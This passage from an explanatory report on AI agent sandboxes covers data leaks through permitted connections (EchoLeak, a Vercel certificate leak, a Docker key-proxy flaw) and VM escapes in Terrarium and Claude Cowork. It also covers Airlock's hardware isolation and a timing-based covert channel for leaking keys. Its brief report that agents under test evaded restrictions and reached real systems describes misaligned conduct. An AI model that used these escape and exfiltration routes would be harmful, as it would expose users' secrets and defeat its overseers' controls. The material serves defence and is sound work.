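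An approved server can contact servers that the sandbox's filter would block. GitLab warns that every service on an allowlist adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections too.

Allowed connections helped make EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, possible in 2025. Copilot answers questions using the user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with planted instructions, and if the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve that email along with private files. The instructions told Copilot to include an image in its answer and to write private data into the image's web address. The user's browser loads images automatically, so it would request that address and send the data without the user clicking anything.

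Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier looked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links, and the web page could load images only from approved sites. The security company Aim Security found that an email could get past the classifier if its instructions seemed to be meant for the human reader, and that the filter missed links written in an alternative format. The approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft's service, which then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it hadn't affected any customers.

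A program that displays a model's answers can stop data from leaking through image requests by refusing to load images from addresses the model has written. Ordinary links can carry the same data in their addresses, but the attacker receives it only when the user clicks.

In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a similar problem in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes an attack in which code in the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server sends the attacker's server a request containing the stolen data. Vercel's filter correctly identified the sandbox's destination as the approved server, since the sandbox never connected to the attacker's server itself.

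AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch. He said Vercel had told AIR that it didn't yet know how to fix the problem and needed time. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule that out.

A sandbox company can't change how every approved server checks certificates. Until there is a patch, a shorter allowlist should at least leave fewer servers that might pass data on. Decrypting the request may not help, because programs exchange certificates while setting up the connection, before they send a request.

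### Filters that misread a name or a rule

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found a flaw that made Claude Code's network proxy approve the wrong destination. A hostname could contain the attacker's domain, then a hidden character that some software treats as the end of the text, then an allowed domain. The proxy's filter read the whole name and approved it because it ended in the allowed domain, but the operating system stopped at the hidden character and connected to the attacker's domain.

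The mistake resembles checking a file path as written and then following its symbolic links. In both cases, one program checks a piece of text and another interprets it differently. A proxy can avoid this by rejecting any hostname that contains invalid characters and connecting to exactly the name it checked.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox exposed users who had chosen the strictest setting, an empty allowlist. They would expect the sandbox to block all traffic, but it didn't enforce the network limit at all, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. Vercel's documentation states that an empty policy blocks all traffic, and sandbox developers should test that case.

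Guan complained that Anthropic fixed the hostname flaw without a public vulnerability record or a mention in its release notes. The company had issued a record for the empty-list flaw, but under the name of a software library that he says most Claude Code users have never heard of. Anthropic replied that its team had found the hostname flaw first. It published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report.

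Anthropic's dates indicate that it didn't need Guan's report to fix the problem, but they don't address his complaint about notifying users. Guan says the flaw had been present since 20 October 2025. Anyone who relied on the allowlist during those five months would need to know about the flaw to decide whether to replace their keys.

A filter can also be missing. If GitLab's sandbox can't start, the agent runs without it by default, and the network rules don't apply. The job's log contains a warning, but if the job finishes normally, nobody may have a reason to read it. From version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab also recommends running a test job that tries the connections and prints the results, which would reveal a missing filter or an empty list that allows everything.

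### Keys sent to an unapproved destination

Docker Sandboxes keeps API keys outside the agent's virtual machine and has a proxy add them to requests, much as Claude Code does with masked credentials. The proxy needs rules for where it may send each key.

Developers can install third-party packaged agent configurations called "kits". When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, says that on later runs Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, and not where the request was going. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by the researcher who found the flaw, says that a kit's author could therefore get a harmless version approved and later publish an update that sent the real key to an attacker.

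Docker didn't ask the developer again. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the logs didn't record that the proxy had attached a key, so the theft looked like any other permitted connection. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now sends each credential only to the destinations the developer approved for it. Docker treats an approval with no destination as missing, so an old or incomplete record can't permit everything. The finder had demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest notes that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

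An approval should expire when the thing the user approved changes. This applies to the project settings that Codex kept trusting after they changed, and here it also applies to the destination.

Once a key has leaked, there may be little time to cancel it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that two researchers at Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 public software packages. In the first round, strangers used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Bots search public packages for keys, so a key sent privately to one attacker may go unused for longer. Still, someone who checks the logs every morning would probably find the leak too late to cancel the key before it is used.

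The researchers also gave some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys restricted permissions. Attackers emptied the accounts behind the unrestricted keys, but nobody ran up charges with the restricted ones. A key is less useful to a thief if it can do only what the agent's task requires.

### What each remedy blocks and breaks

| Remedy | What it blocks | What can still get out | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
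| No network, including name lookups | All network connections from the sandbox | Data in the files the agent hands back | Downloads and any work with online services |
| A narrow allowlist | Connections straight to an attacker's server | Anything an allowed service will publish, store or pass on | Work that needs an unlisted site |
| Request inspection | Unapproved functions and accounts on an allowed service | Data hidden in a permitted request | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
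| Credentials added outside the sandbox | Theft of the key itself | Other private data, and misuse of the account | Connections the proxy can't modify, such as Vercel's for Postgres databases |
| Checks on links and images | Private data written into a new web address | Information in the choice between known addresses | Links to new or personal pages |

Cutting off the network is the most reliable of these, though code may still signal to other programs through shared hardware. How much the cutoff limits an agent depends on when it happens. An agent may need the internet only to install packages, and Vercel lets a developer close the connection afterwards without restarting the sandbox. Because Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, the developer should confirm that the change worked before the agent reads anything untrusted.

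An allowlist suits an agent that needs a few services throughout its task. Narrower entries grant fewer functions. For instance, Tuttle recommends allowing a single storage area instead of a cloud company's whole network.

Inspecting requests can narrow the permission further. The maintainer could let the agent read bug reports but not post comments, even though both use the same GitHub domain. The rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a rule for certain paths only selects which requests to change or redirect, and requests that match no rule go straight to the destination unless the developer adds a final rule that rejects everything else.

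A proxy can also search requests for secrets, but an agent can disguise them. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt included an instruction to encode the credentials before sending them. A search for text that looks like a key could miss the encoded version. Restricting the destination and function is more dependable because the proxy doesn't have to recognise the data.

Adding credentials outside the sandbox protects only those credentials. The agent in the Cowork case uploaded files it had permission to read, and it didn't steal a key.

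Link checks work best when they compare the whole address with addresses that existed before the agent read anything private, much as in Meta's travel assistant. But an attacker could publish 64 pages, one for each character a key might contain. If the check accepted all of them, an agent could leak a 40-character key by opening the page for each character in order. A limit on how many pages the agent can open on an unfamiliar site would make this harder.

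For the bug report, the maintainer could let the sandbox reach only GitHub, have a proxy attach a token limited to one repository, and add a rule that rejects comments. The agent would still have to hand back its fix. If it could read the key file, it could copy the keys into the code, and the maintainer would publish them by accepting the change.

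## When does the isolation itself fail?

A sandbox's isolation fails when code inside it reaches files or programs that should be off limits. A leak through a permitted connection is a different problem, because it can happen while the sandbox works as its developers intended. The risk of an isolation failure depends largely on what the confined code shares with the host, since a bug in any shared part may let the code escape.

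### What the confined code shares

A language-level sandbox runs the agent's code in an interpreter that withholds dangerous functions. The agent's code often runs in the same process as trusted code, with only the interpreter's rules separating the two.

A container gives code its own view of files and processes, but every container on a machine uses the host's kernel. The sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex build with Seatbelt or bubblewrap also use it. The kernel handles hundreds of system calls, and an attacker who exploits a bug in how it handles one of them may gain control of the whole machine. Filters such as seccomp limit which system calls confined code can make.

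gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the host's. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first, then attack the host's kernel through the limited set of calls that gVisor makes. gVisor has had bugs of its own, though. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier research that found vulnerabilities in its network code.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug there controls only the virtual machine. To get further, they have to break the hypervisor, the software that divides up the real hardware, or one of the virtual devices it provides, such as a disk. Firecracker provides only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. A full virtual machine usually has more, and may also share folders with the host.

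A confidential virtual machine also protects its contents from the host. The processor and its firmware stop the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading or changing the machine's memory. This can keep a customer's data from a cloud provider, but it doesn't by itself stop code inside the machine from attacking the devices the host provides.

| Kind of isolation | What the code shares with the host | What an attacker usually has to break |
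|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | A process and its interpreter | The interpreter's restrictions |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel or the container's configuration |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | gVisor, then the kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware, the hypervisor and a few devices | The hypervisor or a device |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware, the hypervisor, more devices and often folders | The hypervisor, a device or the folder sharing |
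| Confidential virtual machine | Hardware, firmware and any devices the host provides | The firmware, the hypervisor or a device |

Stronger isolation often slows programs more, but how much depends on what they do, as gVisor's effect on file-heavy tasks shows. In a test by Abdollahi and colleagues, two programs in separate containers exchanged data at a rate within 13% of their rate without containers.

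The damage from an escape also depends on where the sandbox runs. Anthropic runs code for its chat service, claude.ai, in gVisor containers on its own servers and gives each session a temporary file system. An escape there would threaten Anthropic's systems and its other customers, but not the user's own computer.

### An inherited function in Terrarium

Terrarium is an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere for running Python code written by users or language models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it runs the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that works in browsers and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Pyodide runs inside a Docker container.

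Terrarium gave the confined code a few JavaScript objects, including an imitation of the document object that web pages have. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, traces the vulnerability to this imitation. The developers had overlooked that it inherited functions from a common ancestor, as JavaScript objects ordinarily do. Through these functions, the code could reach the parts of Node.js that run system commands.

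The flaw, CVE-2026-5752, has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. BeyondMachines, a security news site, says an attacker can take control of the host system, whereas CERT/CC says the attacker gets root access (full administrator rights) inside the container. CERT/CC's account fits the design better, because the flaw breaks the language-level sandbox but not Docker's boundary. Root access in the container would still expose any secrets or other users' data stored there, and the attacker could then look for a bug in the shared kernel.

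A developer could fix this mistake by creating the imitation without an ancestor. BeyondMachines says nobody maintains Terrarium any more and no patch will come. It advises people to stop using it, or at least to run it in a dedicated virtual machine and block all outgoing connections from the container.

### A whole disk inside Cowork's virtual machine

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an escape from the much stronger sandbox in Claude Cowork's local version. In May, Anthropic had written that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings.

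According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Cowork on a Mac shared the computer's entire disk with the virtual machine as a writable share. Only the virtual machine's root account could open this share. A background program with root access passed the connected folders on to each session.

The agent's code ran as an ordinary user, so it normally couldn't see the rest of the disk. But the virtual machine's Linux kernel had a known bug, CVE-2026-46331, that let an ordinary user become root. The researchers connected one folder and sent one short message. The agent then escaped, without Cowork ever asking for permission, and could read and change anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

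The hypervisor worked correctly. A bug in a virtual machine's kernel should endanger only that virtual machine, but the shared disk extended the damage to the whole Mac. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) calls the shared disk the most consequential condition in the attack. If Cowork had shared only the connected folders, the same kernel bug would have exposed only those folders.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an attacker became root. Anthropic kept the four inner mechanisms minimal because it expected the outer two to provide most of the isolation. Based on Accomplish AI's evidence, the limit on which folders the agent could see depended on the inner mechanisms, so it disappeared when the agent became root.

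### Who should fix it?

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) says this was because the attack depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and a Linux update would fix it. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI told The Hacker News that a sandbox of this kind is "structurally one bug behind". He argues that similar bugs regularly appear in the same part of Linux.

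The Linux update would stop this attack, which supports Anthropic's view of the immediate cause. But Cowork's design let root access the whole disk, and changing that would also protect users from future kernel bugs. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the share read-only, which would prevent changes but leave the keys readable. Accomplish AI also suggests blocking features that let an ordinary user reach risky parts of the kernel, and not loading parts that Cowork doesn't need.

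The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* gives Accomplish AI's estimate that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed before the issue "was addressed", meaning that new versions of Cowork run the agent's code in the cloud by default. People who run it locally are still exposed if their virtual machine has the vulnerable kernel. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks on users, and the researchers didn't establish whether the escape works on Windows.

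SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an earlier report about Cowork on Windows, which Anthropic answered differently. The security company Armadin started with a program on the host and used it to take over the virtual machine. A Windows service accepts commands for the virtual machine only from software that Anthropic has signed, but Armadin got its own code to run inside Anthropic's signed app. The service then passed on two settings without checking them, one that let Armadin run commands as root and another that turned off the network allowlist. Anthropic replied in March that this didn't qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

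This is a reasonable answer to Armadin's attack, since a program on the host can usually read the user's files and use the network without Cowork's help. Cowork does give the program somewhere to hide, because endpoint security products have trouble monitoring the virtual machine. The same answer wouldn't work for SharedRoot, which starts with code inside the virtual machine. Cowork runs such code there so that it will be contained if it turns out to be hostile.

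In its May account, Anthropic took the failure of its own Cowork proxy as a sign that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". SharedRoot only partly supports this lesson. The hypervisor held again, and the attack escaped through a share that Anthropic had set up. But the attack began with a bug in Linux, which people have tested for far longer than any agent product. Long use makes software safer, but a kernel as large as Linux still has undiscovered bugs, so it is safest to keep confined code away from as much of it as possible.

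### Airlock puts the controls in a second machine

Agents under test in 2026 also left their intended environments. According to the security company Sophos, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions through a previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic's agents reached real companies' systems because of miscommunication and misconfigured tests.

Airlock, a research design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that an agent may take over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues built it on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under a policy. In OpenShell, a program called the supervisor checks the agent's connections and adds credentials to its requests. The supervisor and the agent may run in separate containers on one kernel, and an agent that took over that kernel could change the policy, steal the credentials and rewrite the logs.

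Airlock moves the supervisor into a second confidential virtual machine, here called the control machine. The agent can't read the control machine's memory, and neither can the host. If the maintainer's coding agent ran this way, the stranger's bug report would have this effect:

1. The maintainer gives the control machine a list of permitted destinations, a list of permitted files and the GitHub token. The agent's machine receives only a fake token.
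2. The firmware checks that the two machines are running the expected software and that their policies match. It creates an area of memory that only they can use and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change these rules afterwards.
3. The agent starts work. Its machine has no independent disk or network connection, so it sends every file and network request to the control machine.
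4. The agent fetches the bug report. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, replaces the fake token with the real one and makes the connection itself.
5. The planted instruction leads the agent to exploit a kernel bug, and it becomes root in its own machine. It asks for the key file, but the control machine refuses because the file isn't on the list.
6. The agent tries to contact the stranger's address, and the supervisor refuses that too.

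An agent that becomes root can forge requests, but the control machine treats all requests as untrusted anyway. Airlock's file rules are outside the agent's machine, whereas in SharedRoot the rule that hid the rest of the disk was inside the machine that the agent had taken over.

The control machine also logs what the agent does and sends the records to a Microsoft service that can add entries but never change or delete them. A new encrypted web connection can't open until the service has stored a record of it. If an attacker later took over the control machine as well, the policy and credentials would no longer be safe, but the earlier records would survive. The attacker could hide only the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests.

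### What the second machine costs

No commercial processor with the necessary Arm security features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each one six times per configuration.

| Measurement | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
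| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |
| Local computing time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Total time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Total time per task, with the outside log | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |

The agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model, so a 33% increase in local computing time adds only 7% to the total task time. The outside log adds about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection, and tasks opened about 15 connections on average. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. The number of steps also varied between runs, so small differences in total time may be partly due to chance.

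Socket throughput, the rate of data exchange, was 51 to 70% lower between the two machines than between two programs in one machine. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card, so this alone shouldn't slow a download. Local tool calls in network-heavy tasks still took 39% longer, and the researchers think the lower throughput may contribute.

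File access was at most 14% slower in most tests, but writing small pieces of data and waiting for the disk to confirm each one took 2.5 times as long. That could matter for an agent that works with a local database.

Airlock also adds more than 9,000 lines of code to the firmware and the control machine, by the researchers' count, and a mistake in that code could undermine the protection. The researchers tested whether the design works and how fast it is, but they based their case for its security on analysis of the design. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy is a reason to have outside experts attack such code before anyone relies on it.

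### What hardware isolation leaves open

Abdollahi and colleagues say Airlock's guarantees don't cover the misuse of permitted services. If the maintainer's policy allows comments on bug reports, a hijacked agent can post private data from a file it is allowed to read. Airlock would record the connection but wouldn't detect the theft. A permitted service could also reveal the real token by repeating the agent's request in its reply. The guarantees also exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, and attempts to stop the system from working.

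An agent may also be able to send data without a network connection, through hardware it shares with another program. Suppose the agent keeps a processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leaves it idle for one second to signal a 0. A cooperating program on the same processor can recover the bits by timing its own work. At that rate, a 240-bit key would take four minutes. An allowlist can't block this because no data crosses the network.

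The attacker needs a program on the same computer to receive the signal, so a stranger who can only file a bug report couldn't use this method alone. The risk is greater on a cloud server shared by several customers, or where an agent might cooperate with software on the host. Airlock removes some of these hidden channels by ending shared memory between the agent's machine and the host. But the agent's machine must still request some device settings from the host, and it could encode data in those requests or their timing. Channels that rely on competition for the processor and other shared hardware also remain. Running the agent on a separate computer would close those that depend on a shared processor, but it requires extra hardware.

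### Can anyone grade a sandbox?

Severity scores are a poor guide to how well a sandbox will protect its user. Terrarium's flaw scores 9.3, although CERT/CC describes access only within the container. The Linux bug behind SharedRoot exposed a whole Mac, yet SOCRadar reports a score of 7.8 from Linux's developers and 6.7 from Ubuntu and Red Hat, which made different assumptions about what an attacker would need. These scores apply to the kernel bug wherever it occurs, so they can't reflect Cowork's shared disk.

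Anthropic has compared its own sandboxes by overhead, reliance on the user's judgement and the damage a compromised agent could do. It said the damage in Cowork would be limited to the folders shared with the virtual machine. SharedRoot tested that assessment two months later, and on the researchers' Mac the damage extended to every file the user could open.

Attestation is a more formal check, in which the hardware and firmware produce signed evidence of the software and rules a machine is running. With Airlock, a booking website could use this evidence to confirm that a request came from an agent under a known policy. The check would show whether an operator had left out the sandbox or loaded different software. But it can't reveal a mistake in the approved design, so a sandbox that shared too many files would pass if the website's records listed that version as correct.
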